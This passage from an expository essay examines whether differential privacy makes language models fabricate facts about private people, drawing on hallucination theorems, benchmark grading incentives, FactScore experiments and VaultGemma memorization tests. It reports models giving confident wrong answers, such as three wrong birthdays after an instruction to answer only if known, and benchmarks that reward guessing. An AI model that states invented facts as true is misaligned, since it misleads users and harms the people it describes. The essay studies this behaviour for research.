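A developer would also need to know who appears in each document. Emails list their senders and recipients, and papers list their authors, but a web page has no field for the people it mentions. If Alice's message to Bob mentioned a third person's illness, protecting only the sender and recipient would leave that person unprotected. Ganesh and colleagues assume that developers know who appears in each document, but they note that this information can be hard to obtain, as when a developer would have to identify the faces in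 photographs.

### A celebrity, a councillor and a choir treasurer

Suppose that a celebrity's birthday appears in 5,000 sequences, a town councillor's in two, and Osterwold's in one. These are the ceilings at ε = 2 if each fact starts from a blind guess:

| Person | Guarantee for each sequence | Guarantee for everything about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | no limit | 2% |
| Councillor | 15% | 2% |
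| Osterwold | 2% | 2% |

A guarantee that covers each sequence separately still allows the model to learn about the celebrity. A guarantee that covers all the text about one person would protect Osterwold no matter how many pages mention her, but it would also prevent the model from learning a head of government's birthday almost as much as it prevents it from learning hers. A developer could treat text about public figures as public data and leave it outside the guarantee. Someone would then have to decide who counts as a public figure, which is hard in the councillor's case.

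The number of records also varies by fact. The councillor's birthday may be on two pages while her office phone number is on fifty, because directories copy it from the council's website. A model could then give her phone number correctly and still get her age wrong.

Tests of VaultGemma show that a privacy guarantee for each training sequence becomes weak when text repeats across sequences. Diwan and colleagues gave the model the openings of about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger non-private model with the same training mixture. In one case it completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long string that nobody could guess. By the group formula with δ included, this was very unlikely unless the string appeared in about a dozen or more training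 sequences.

Diwan and colleagues also prompted VaultGemma with common first names and phrases such as "You can call". In two of 200 attempts, the output matched a real person. One match was to a London council employee, and the output included the correct employer and an email address that exists. Without access to the training data, the researchers couldn't confirm that VaultGemma had seen this person's details. Two matches are also too few to estimate how often this happens.

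At ε = 2, the privacy guarantee no longer limits how well a model can know the councillor's birthday once three pages print it, but a private model may need more than three pages to learn it. Ramesh and colleagues found that small models trained at ε = 13 or below failed to learn invented facts that appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. If her birthday appears on between 3 and 60 pages, the guarantee no longer keeps it private, and the model may still get it wrong.

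## Must a model that lacks a fact invent one?

A model that hasn't learned the councillor's birthday could avoid a false answer by declining to answer or giving only a rough age. The argument's fourth premise is that it will name a date anyway, and some models do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

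Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason to expect a model that lacks a fact to invent one. Their theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and most of the disagreement about the fourth premise is about whether the theorem's conditions hold for the models people use.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the other facts in the data. Kalai and Vempala's main example is who ate what, when, where and why. Another example would be a notice that Henrike Osterwold became treasurer of a local choir on a particular date. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow a rule that a model can learn, and there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

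The proof starts from the missing mass, the probability that the next document will state a fact that appears nowhere in the training data. Nobody can observe this directly, but an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, comes close. It divides the number of singletons, facts that appear in only one document, by the number of documents, n. If one document is removed at random, the rest lack its fact exactly when that fact is a singleton, so the share of singletons is the chance that a document states a fact the others lack. In Feldman's Zipf example, singletons make up about 17% of the samples, and unseen items account for about 17% of new questions.

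In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

fabrication rate ≥ singletons / n − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false claims) − 7/√n

The fabrication rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. Miscalibration ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if, for every probability z, the statements that the model generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in real text. The third term is tiny when there are vastly more possible false statements than true ones, and the last term allows for sampling error.

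Suppose a model learns from a million club notices, and 300,000 of the facts in them appear exactly once. Suppose also that there are a billion possible false notices for every true one. The first term is then 0.30, the third is 0.0000003 and the last is 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must fabricate at least 29.3% of its notices. With a miscalibration of 0.2, the minimum drops to 9.3%. At about 0.3 or higher, the bound no longer requires any fabrication.

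About 30% of new real notices state a fact that the training data lacks, so about 30% of a calibrated model's output must also be unseen statements, meaning ones absent from its training data. Almost all unseen statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones. Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum in general. They describe a calibrated algorithm that mostly repeats facts from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random, and its fabrication rate never exceeds the share of singletons.

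The bound applies even to a model that has memorized every notice perfectly, because singletons are used to measure how much the data leaves out, not how well the model recalls facts it saw once. The rate of invention should therefore differ between kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches are singletons, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of academic articles tend to appear in several places, so there is no such reason to invent them. Models have still invented them, perhaps because they lack the capacity to store them all.

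The theorem doesn't involve privacy, but the same reasoning suggests how private training could raise the minimum. At a strict ε, a model can hardly distinguish a fact it saw once from one it never saw. In the Zipf example, unseen items and singletons together have a share of about 25%, so a calibrated private model would have to spread about 25% of its output over statements it can't tell from false ones, compared with 17% for a non-private model. This is probably the best theoretical argument that privacy increases fabrication, but it applies only to calibrated models.

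### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The result assumes calibration, which a developer can give up. If a model replaced every unseen club notice with "I don't know", it would not fabricate anything, but it would be badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because "I don't know" does not make up 30% of real club newsletters.

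Such a model could still be well calibrated internally and abstain whenever its confidence is low. The false claims come from drawing statements at random in proportion to that confidence, as a language model does unless its developers train or program it otherwise.

The theorem also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt and that its training data contains no errors and at most one fact per document. The bound counts false statements across everything the model writes about, so it gives no rate for any one person. Kalai and Vempala expect errors in the data and unusual prompts to increase false statements, but they concede that other departures from these assumptions, such as documents with several facts, might lower the minimum rate.

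A more basic objection is to regularity, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that under this assumption a model would have almost no chance of discovering an unseen truth. They add a "frontier" of statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If a model's guesses there are right with probability q, it makes q/(1 − q) true claims for every false one. They trained models on materials science and genomics datasets with different shares of singletons, and a higher share led to more correct discoveries.

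This objection is stronger for some facts about people than for others. If nine in ten retired piano teachers own a piano, a model that guesses that Osterwold and others like her own one will be right nine times in ten. If it guesses their birthdays, it will be right about once in 365 times. Kalai and Vempala's assumption is close to correct for birthdays, phone numbers and street addresses, which are also the facts that private training does most to keep a model from learning.

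### Adding questions and "I don't know"

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues remove two of the limitations by including prompts and abstention. Their central idea is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, so whatever makes recognition difficult will also cause false output.

To make this precise, the paper sets up a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Every plausible statement is either valid or an error. Half of the test cases are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if one treats a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem, in its version without prompts, is

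error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − c

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, c, is a weak form of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts as valid with how often real text contains those statements.

The proof follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. It may accept errors, each of which has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model must generate those errors at least a tenth of the time. It may also reject valid statements. If the rejected statements make up a tenth of real text, about a tenth of a calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest of that tenth must be errors. The share of errors accepted and the share of real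 text rejected add up to twice the misclassification rate, because half of the test cases are errors and half are valid statements.

The term c should be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. If c were large, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

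Birthdays are the paper's main example of a fact with no pattern to learn. Each question has one correct date, 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" as a further valid reply. With N training examples, the bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ singletons / N − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c

with probability at least 99%. If N is 100 million and 20% of the examples are singletons, a calibrated model must give a wrong date for about 18% of the questions. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would be wrong on only about 20%, so there is little room between the two limits. The 2024 bound would have been useless here, because with only 364 false dates for each true one, its third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points.

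The bound holds even when the training text contains "I don't know", because calibration ties how often a model abstains to how often such statements appear in the text. People rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday. If nearly every text that raises the subject goes on to give a date, a calibrated model will nearly always give one too, whether or not it has learned the right one.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. As a counterexample to the claim that all language models must fabricate, they describe an uncalibrated system that never does so because it answers only what it can with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

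### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn a text predictor into an assistant, which usually reduces false claims. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guesswork to how the field grades models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

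This kind of grading also discourages vague answers. A model asked for a date may be able to support nothing more precise than "sometime in autumn", but a grader that expects a day and a month will mark that answer wrong.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. At a 90% threshold, the model loses nine points for a mistake, so a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average.

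In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers tested how accuracy scores treat a simple method for reducing false answers. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the method.

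The experiment demonstrates the incentive convincingly. It is weaker evidence that the incentive explains why released models guess, because it changed how the models' answers were filtered, not how the models were trained. Search tools don't remove the incentive. When a search for Osterwold finds nothing, a model can still raise its expected score by guessing if the benchmark measures only accuracy.

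### Experiments with singletons and deliberate miscalibration

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether fabrication rises with singletons and falls with miscalibration. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which would explain why the fabrication rate stayed well below the singleton rate.

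They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies that each gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The models again produced fewer fabricated claims when the training data had fewer singletons.

Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data. In one test on the smallest T5 model, where about 28% of the data appeared only once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut the fabrication rate by roughly 40%. The effect depended on the type of model. In the four GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased fabrication, and repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of them.

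The researchers think repetition makes a model overconfident about a few facts, so that it produces those more often and uncertain ones less often. If so, the model fabricates less partly because it writes about other things, which wouldn't help someone who asks about Osterwold. Miao and Kearns also measured accuracy on direct questions, such as a request for a named person's birthday. Accuracy stayed about the same as before the repetition, while models trained without repetition slowly kept improving.

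Repetition is also hard to combine with differential privacy. If a developer repeats the choir's page ten times and each copy counts as a record, the privacy guarantee for the page weakens from ε to 10ε under group privacy. Repeating only public text would avoid this problem. The experiments support the general relationship Kalai and Vempala describe, but they don't provide a way to prevent fabricated answers about private individuals.

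### A private generator that stops making mistakes

The theorems so far require calibration and do not address privacy. In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) drop the calibration requirement and ask whether a private algorithm can learn to produce only valid statements, when any valid statements are acceptable.

Their model is a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a numbered, possibly endless list (a countable collection) and reveals its strings one by one. After each, the generator must output a string of its own. It wins if, from some point on, every string it outputs is valid and hasn't appeared before.

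The DP guarantee must cover the generator's outputs over the whole infinite game, where neighbouring inputs differ in one revealed string. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that a generator can meet this requirement and still win for every countable collection, however small ε is.

Their algorithm counts how many of the revealed strings are not in each candidate language. Swapping one string changes each count by at most one, so moderate random noise is enough to hide the swap. The algorithm updates the counts less and less often, which keeps the total privacy loss within ε even though the game never ends. It ranks the languages by their noisy counts and takes the strings that the top-ranked languages share, adding languages one at a time as long as the shared set stays infinite. The true language contains every revealed string, so it eventually stays near the top of the ranking, and from then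 on every string in the shared set is valid.

For some collections of k languages, a private generator needs on the order of k/ε strings before it can be reliable, while a non-private one needs only one. With 1,000 languages, k/ε is 500 at ε = 2 and 2,000 at ε = 0.5, though the theorem gives the actual requirement only up to a constant factor.

This is a stronger counterexample to the mathematical reading of "must" than a system that refuses every question, because the generator keeps producing new and valid output. But it doesn't settle what happens when a user asks about a named person, because the generator selects its own output. For example, suppose two candidate languages share infinitely many true sentences about arithmetic, but one also contains "Osterwold is the choir's treasurer" and the other contains "Osterwold is the choir's secretary". The generator can succeed by producing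 arithmetic forever, without ever determining which position Osterwold holds.

In the harder problem of identification, the algorithm must name the true language. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no private algorithm can do this reliably for a pair of languages like these when an opponent controls the order of the strings. If the strings are independent random draws from the true language, private identification becomes possible for the pair, because the sentence that distinguishes the two languages keeps appearing. A model that sees the choir's page only once doesn't have that repetition to learn from.

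Avoiding invention can also narrow the range of what a model produces. Kalai and colleagues cite related results that do not involve privacy, showing that for broad classes of languages, a generator that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce some valid ones.

### How often current models guess

If ignorance forced models to invent answers, models with similar knowledge should make similar numbers of false claims. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA:

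| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models gave almost the same share of correct answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. If ranked by accuracy, o4-mini would still be slightly ahead. OpenAI concludes, as Kalai and colleagues do, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

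OpenAI also has a test about people, PersonQA, which it describes as an evaluation "that aims to elicit hallucinations" (quoted by Willison in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*). Techzine reported in *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* that the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for o4-mini. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures show little about current chatbots, but they do show that newer models don't automatically fabricate less about people. Unlike the SimpleQA comparison, they don't measure a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to guess.

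The firm Artificial Analysis measures that readiness more directly in a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% in April 2026 and an accuracy of 57%, the highest on the test up to then. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%.

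By late 2026 the leading models' rates differed widely. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, and a model can achieve a low rate by abstaining on questions it might have got right. The comparison also doesn't show which design choices caused the differences. Still, a rate of 4% is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model must invent whatever it doesn't know.

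These rates can be combined with the Zipf example, in which a model that learns singletons lacks the answer to 17% of questions and one that ignores them lacks the answer to 25%. The table gives the share of all questions that would receive a false answer:

| Model | Guesses on 4% of what it lacks | Guesses on 59% of what it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Learns singletons | 0.7% | 10% |
| Ignores singletons | 1% | 15% |

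Ignoring singletons, as a strictly private model would have to, makes false answers about one and a half times as common in either column. Moving from the lower guessing rate to the higher one makes them about fifteen times as common. The calculation assumes that private training doesn't change the guessing rate, which needs to be tested on models trained with DP.

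## Do privately trained language models make more false claims?

If private training changed only what a model knows, it would add false answers in proportion to the facts the model lost. Ramesh and colleagues ran what seems to be the only direct test of what happens in practice. Reference sources supported a smaller share of the claims made by their privately fine-tuned models, mainly because each text contained fewer supported claims. The number of unsupported claims in each text hardly rose.

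### Fine-tuning on new Wikipedia articles

To measure what a model learns under DP, Ramesh and colleagues needed facts that it couldn't have already learned. They chose GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters whose training data stops in 2020, and collected Wikipedia articles that appeared later, 124 about AI and 231 about science. Most of the AI articles describe things too recent to be in GPT-J's training data, such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Many of the ideas in the science articles are older, so the training data could already include something about them.

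The researchers added 20,000 other Wikipedia articles because DP-SGD works badly on small datasets. They then fine-tuned GPT-J to write an article when given its title. They trained one version without privacy protection and two with guarantees of ε = 16 and ε = 8 for each sequence of 512 tokens. DP makes it hard to learn anything that appears in only one sequence, so the researchers picked AI topics that overlap, such as DeepSeek the company and DeepSeek the chatbot, which have separate articles.

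They also tested two models that had not been trained on the new articles. One was GPT-J as released. The other, which they call "task-tuned", had been trained without DP to write Wikipedia articles, but only on older topics.

Each model wrote several articles per topic. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split every article into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The FactScore is the share of claims that it found to be supported:

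| Version of GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the new articles, no DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Trained on the new articles, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Trained on the new articles, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| As released | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Task-tuned on older articles | 30.3% | 52.6% |

Private training lowered scores by four to six points on AI topics and by about two and a half on science topics. All four drops are statistically significant if every generated article counts as a separate observation. But several articles on one topic tend to share the same errors, so a topic-by-topic comparison is more convincing. Ramesh and colleagues compared each model's worst article on each topic, and all the drops remained significant except the one at ε = 16 on AI topics (p = 0.079).

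The size of the effect also depends on which model does the checking. The researchers repeated the science evaluation with two other checkers at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most probable ones. With a small Llama model as the checker, private training lowered scores by two to three points at the lowest temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the non-private model's score by 3.7 points, so the choice of temperature mattered at least as much as private training did. With a version of DeepSeek-R1 as the checker, the gap was under two points at the lowest temperature. At a temperature of 0.7 it disappeared, with scores of 45.5% without DP, 45.5% at ε = 16 and 45.8% at ε = 8.

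The private and non-private runs also used different training settings. The non-private model trained on batches of 8 for 15 passes through the data, and the private models on batches of 4,096 for 20 passes, so the non-private model received nearly 400 times as many updates. The researchers also gave the private models' learned changes 16 times as much weight, to keep the noise from obscuring them. Hu and colleagues found that training settings can greatly change what a model learns at the same ε, so these choices may account for part of the gap. The main comparison has no run with the private settings but without clipping or noise, which would separate the effect of the settings from that of privacy.

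### Fewer true claims rather than more false ones

The most informative comparison is with the two models that never saw the new articles, the task-tuned model and the released model. Both private models scored slightly above the task-tuned model on both sets of topics. They also scored above the released model in three of four comparisons. The exception was ε = 8 on AI topics, where the private model scored 1.3 points lower, a difference that Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge could be chance. If noise in training filled a model with falsehoods, the private models should have scored well below both. They had lost most of the benefit of training on the new articles, but they were about as accurate as models that had never been trained on them.

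The number of claims per article points the same way. The researchers report it to show that differences in length don't explain their result. Multiplying it by the FactScore gives a rough count of supported and unsupported claims:

| Topics and guarantee | Claims per article | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no DP | 11.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| AI, ε = 16 | 10.6 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| AI, ε = 8 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
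| Science, no DP | 9.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Science, ε = 16 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Science, ε = 8 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

These figures are approximate because they are products of averages, but a separate count in the paper agrees with them. After grouping claims that say nearly the same thing, Ramesh and colleagues counted 1,198 supported groups on AI topics without DP and 1,019 at ε = 8. Unsupported groups rose from 1,992 to 2,011. On science topics, supported groups fell by 18% and unsupported groups by 8% at ε = 8.

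These articles would therefore contain about as many unsupported claims with DP as without it, and fewer supported ones. On these figures, DP fine-tuning would barely change the number of false claims a model writes about Henrike Osterwold, which is what matters to her. The share of claims that are unsupported matters more to a user deciding whether to believe any one sentence, and that share rose with DP.

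A count of claims also doesn't measure how wrong they are. When prompted with "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system from Google DeepMind, the non-private GPT-J correctly described a model but said its purpose was to generate molecular structures, which is wrong. GPT-J trained at ε = 16 described a first-person shooter with two types of enemies, and at ε = 8 it described a free-to-play video game and named development studios. A similar difference for Osterwold would be between calling her the choir's secretary and calling her a lawyer.

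Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models often repeated the same false claim across several articles on a topic. The ratio of recurring supported claims to recurring unsupported ones fell from 0.49 without DP to 0.34 at ε = 8 on AI topics, and from 1.26 to 0.88 on science topics. The task-tuned model, which was trained without noise, had almost the same ratios as the model at ε = 8 (0.35 and 0.89), so the repetition probably comes from a lack of information about the topic. Ramesh and colleagues conclude instead that DP systematically shifts a model's output toward falsehood.

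They also argue that the private models weren't simply relying on what GPT-J had already learned. The private models' predictions differed from the released model's more on the new articles than on older ones, and their training error had fallen. This shows that the private models learned something, but that could be the typical phrasing of an article about a chatbot rather than any fact about DeepSeek.

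A further test supports the view that the problem is missing knowledge. On 250 older articles from GPT-J's original training data, the FactScore was 30.4% without DP, 29.5% at ε = 16, 30.6% at ε = 8 and 29.7% for the released model. If the noise itself caused falsehoods, it should have lowered the scores on these topics too. Private fine-tuning left old knowledge intact but added little new knowledge.

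### What human readers found

FactScore relies on a language model's judgement, so Ramesh and colleagues asked five computer science students to rate claims about AI topics. They chose 15 articles where the non-private model and the model at ε = 16 both had FactScores of at least 50%, and 15 where both scored lower. The students could use search engines. For each claim they judged separately whether it was true and whether the Wikipedia article supported it:

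| Articles and model | True | Supported by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Higher FactScores, no DP | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Higher FactScores, ε = 16 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Lower FactScores, no DP | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Lower FactScores, ε = 16 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The ratings suggest that FactScore overrated the private model. The students found much less support for the private model's claims, even though the researchers had chosen articles in the same FactScore range. The students also agreed with the automated checker less often on the private text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.23 to 0.34 for the private model and just under 0.5 for the non-private one. Private training could therefore lower factual accuracy on AI topics by more than four points.

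Yet the two models differed much less in truth than in support. In the lower group, the private model's claims had half as much support but were about equally likely to be true. The paper counts true but unsupported claims as hallucinations, which makes sense for studying what a model has learned but matters less to someone worried about false statements. For that person, the relevant differences are 8 points in one group and 1 point in the other, from 15 articles each and without a significance test.

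### VaultGemma, private from the start

Fine-tuning adds a little private data to a model that has already learned a great deal, whereas VaultGemma was trained privately from the start. Sinha and McKenna report that its developers used the same 13 trillion tokens as for Google's earlier Gemma 2 models and made 100,000 updates, each with a batch of about 518,000 sequences. These figures imply that a typical sequence was used in only about four updates.

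VaultGemma's developers filtered out certain personal information before training, so the model's ignorance about private people isn't all due to DP. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a short document with seven copies, group privacy gives a combined ε of 14 instead of 2.

Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma write articles on the same topics, along with three comparable models and an older one:

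| Model | AI | Science | Older random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1B parameters, ε ≤ 2) | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemma (2B) | 49.6% | 51.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma scored 5 to 12 points below every other Gemma model on all three sets. These gaps are significant and larger than the ones from fine-tuning. VaultGemma also did no better than GPT-2 XL on the science articles, although it had probably trained on them and GPT-2 XL could not have. OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in 2019, before any of those articles existed, and excluded Wikipedia from its training data. A test on each model's worst article per topic slightly favoured GPT-2 XL.

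On AI topics, VaultGemma did far better than GPT-2 XL, so private training did not prevent it from learning about events after 2019. One likely reason is that thousands of web pages discuss ChatGPT, while very few discuss follicular drug delivery, one of the science topics. This would fit Sinha and McKenna's description of VaultGemma as generally able to supply a fact found in many training sequences.

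None of the non-private Gemma models exactly matches the private one. Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters, while Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data. Ramesh and colleagues explain that they could not feasibly train a matched pair because DP requires enormous batches. Some of the 5 to 12 points may therefore come from differences other than privacy.

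The loss is much larger on direct questions than in free writing. Sinha and McKenna report that the privately trained VaultGemma got 11.2% right on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2. VaultGemma's score was nearly three quarters lower than Gemma 3's. The gap was much smaller on SIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations. VaultGemma got 46.2% and Gemma 3 got 49.3%.

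A model writing freely can fill an article with safe statements, but these don't answer a specific question, such as who looks after a choir's money. If neither model abstained, Gemma 3 would get 60% of trivia questions wrong and VaultGemma 89%. FactScores may therefore understate how often a private model would be wrong when asked about particular facts, unless it can abstain.

### Why a bigger private model is hard to build

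A developer might hope to recover the lost facts by training a larger model for longer. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, examined how far that could go. They trained models of the BERT type, which fill in missing words, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. For each size they tried 18 levels of noise and fitted a function that predicts the model's error from its size, the number of updates and the noise-batch ratio:

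noise-batch ratio = standard deviation of the noise / number of examples in the batch

The ratio measures how much noise remains after averaging over a batch. A larger batch reduces it, because the total noise doesn't grow with the batch. But larger batches use computing power that could otherwise go into a larger model.

As a result, the best private model for a given amount of computation is at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters under DP and about 10 billion without it. Extra computing power also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, going beyond 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters gains little unless the developer also finds more data or accepts less privacy.

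McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a billion-parameter model with ε at about 10 could take data from a billion people, if each person contributes one sequence. They also found that weakening privacy doesn't quickly remove its effect on training. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone finding out whether a record was in the data, the best balance between model size and training data was closer to the balance for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

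They measured how well models predict missing words, not whether their claims are true. Still, a model limited to a tenth of the usual size presumably has room for fewer facts, including facts about a celebrity who appears on 5,000 pages. A privacy guarantee that covers each sequence separately gives her no real protection, so private training could make a model wrong about public figures without giving them any privacy in return.

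### Noise and flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues suggest another way DP could cause false claims, besides keeping a model from learning facts. They found that private training flattens a model's predictions, spreading the probability of the next token over more candidates. They measured this on GPT-J by counting the tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and by taking the exponential of the entropy, which gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. Both measures were higher for the private models, and the difference was larger at ε = 8.

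Flatter predictions raise the chance of drawing a wrong token, as a higher temperature does. But the private models' predictions were also flatter on older articles, where the models were no less accurate. To explain the difference between older and new articles, the researchers compared each private model's most likely tokens with the non-private model's. The overlap was about 0.71 on older articles and 0.62 on new ones, where 1 would mean identical sets. The researchers infer that on new topics the noise moves probability toward incorrect alternatives.

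A simpler explanation fits equally well. The non-private model had learned the new articles and the private ones mostly hadn't, so their predictions would differ on those articles even if the noise did no other harm. A model that hasn't learned whether AlphaEvolve is a video game or a computer program should assign probability to both. Measuring the task-tuned model's overlap in the same way would help decide between the two explanations.

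Their other evidence comes from a bigram model like the ones Miao and Kearns used. Every statement names a person, a food and a place. There are 25,000 possible combinations, and 2,000 of them are "true". The model learns from 200 true statements by counting how often each item follows another. For the private version, the researchers added random noise to the count of every possible pair, including pairs that never occurred, and set negative results to zero. The more noise they added, the more false statements the model generated.

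With 40 people and 25 foods there are 1,000 possible pairs, and 200 statements can fill at most 200 of them. At ε = 2, after negative values are removed, the noise would add an average of 0.75 to each of the 800 or more empty pairs. The model then has at least 600 imaginary observations and 200 real ones, so it samples from the imaginary ones three times as often as from the real ones.

In this case the noise creates false claims as well as ignorance. But the developer could prevent most of them by deleting every noisy count below 6. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Only about seven of 800 empty pairs would survive. Nearly all the true pairs that occurred once would disappear too, so the model would omit rare facts instead of inventing them. DP-SGD, by contrast, doesn't add noise to a count for every conceivable statement. The bigram experiment shows that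 careless use of DP can produce fabrication, but it is weak evidence about large models.

One possible remedy is a variant of DP-SGD that adds less noise to the parameters rated most important. When Ramesh and colleagues tried it on GPT-J, FactScores were about the same as with standard DP-SGD. They also note that the variant's privacy proof appears incomplete, because where the noise is added depends on the private data.

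### How often must a private model see a fact?

Wikipedia articles repeat facts in ways that are hard to count, so Ramesh and colleagues ran another experiment with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country called Zephyria. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in every pass through the data, with five facts at each frequency. They trained two versions of GPT-2 for 15 passes, one pre-trained and the other starting from random parameters. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

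Without DP, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, however often they appeared. For ε = 1,311 the paper gives two figures for this model, 7 in one passage and 30 in another. The 7 is more plausible, because the same passage gives 30 for the model that started from random parameters. That model learned no facts at any stricter privacy setting.

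These thresholds are hard to apply elsewhere because the dataset was tiny. Five facts at each of six frequencies make 580 statements per pass, so a fact with 60 copies makes up a tenth of the data and appears six or seven times in a typical batch of 64. In VaultGemma's training, a fact found in 60 sequences would appear in about one batch in 400. A large corpus also contains related text that might help a model learn a fact, while an invented capital has no such text. The experiment shows clearly that stricter privacy requires more repetition, but not how many web pages a real model needs.

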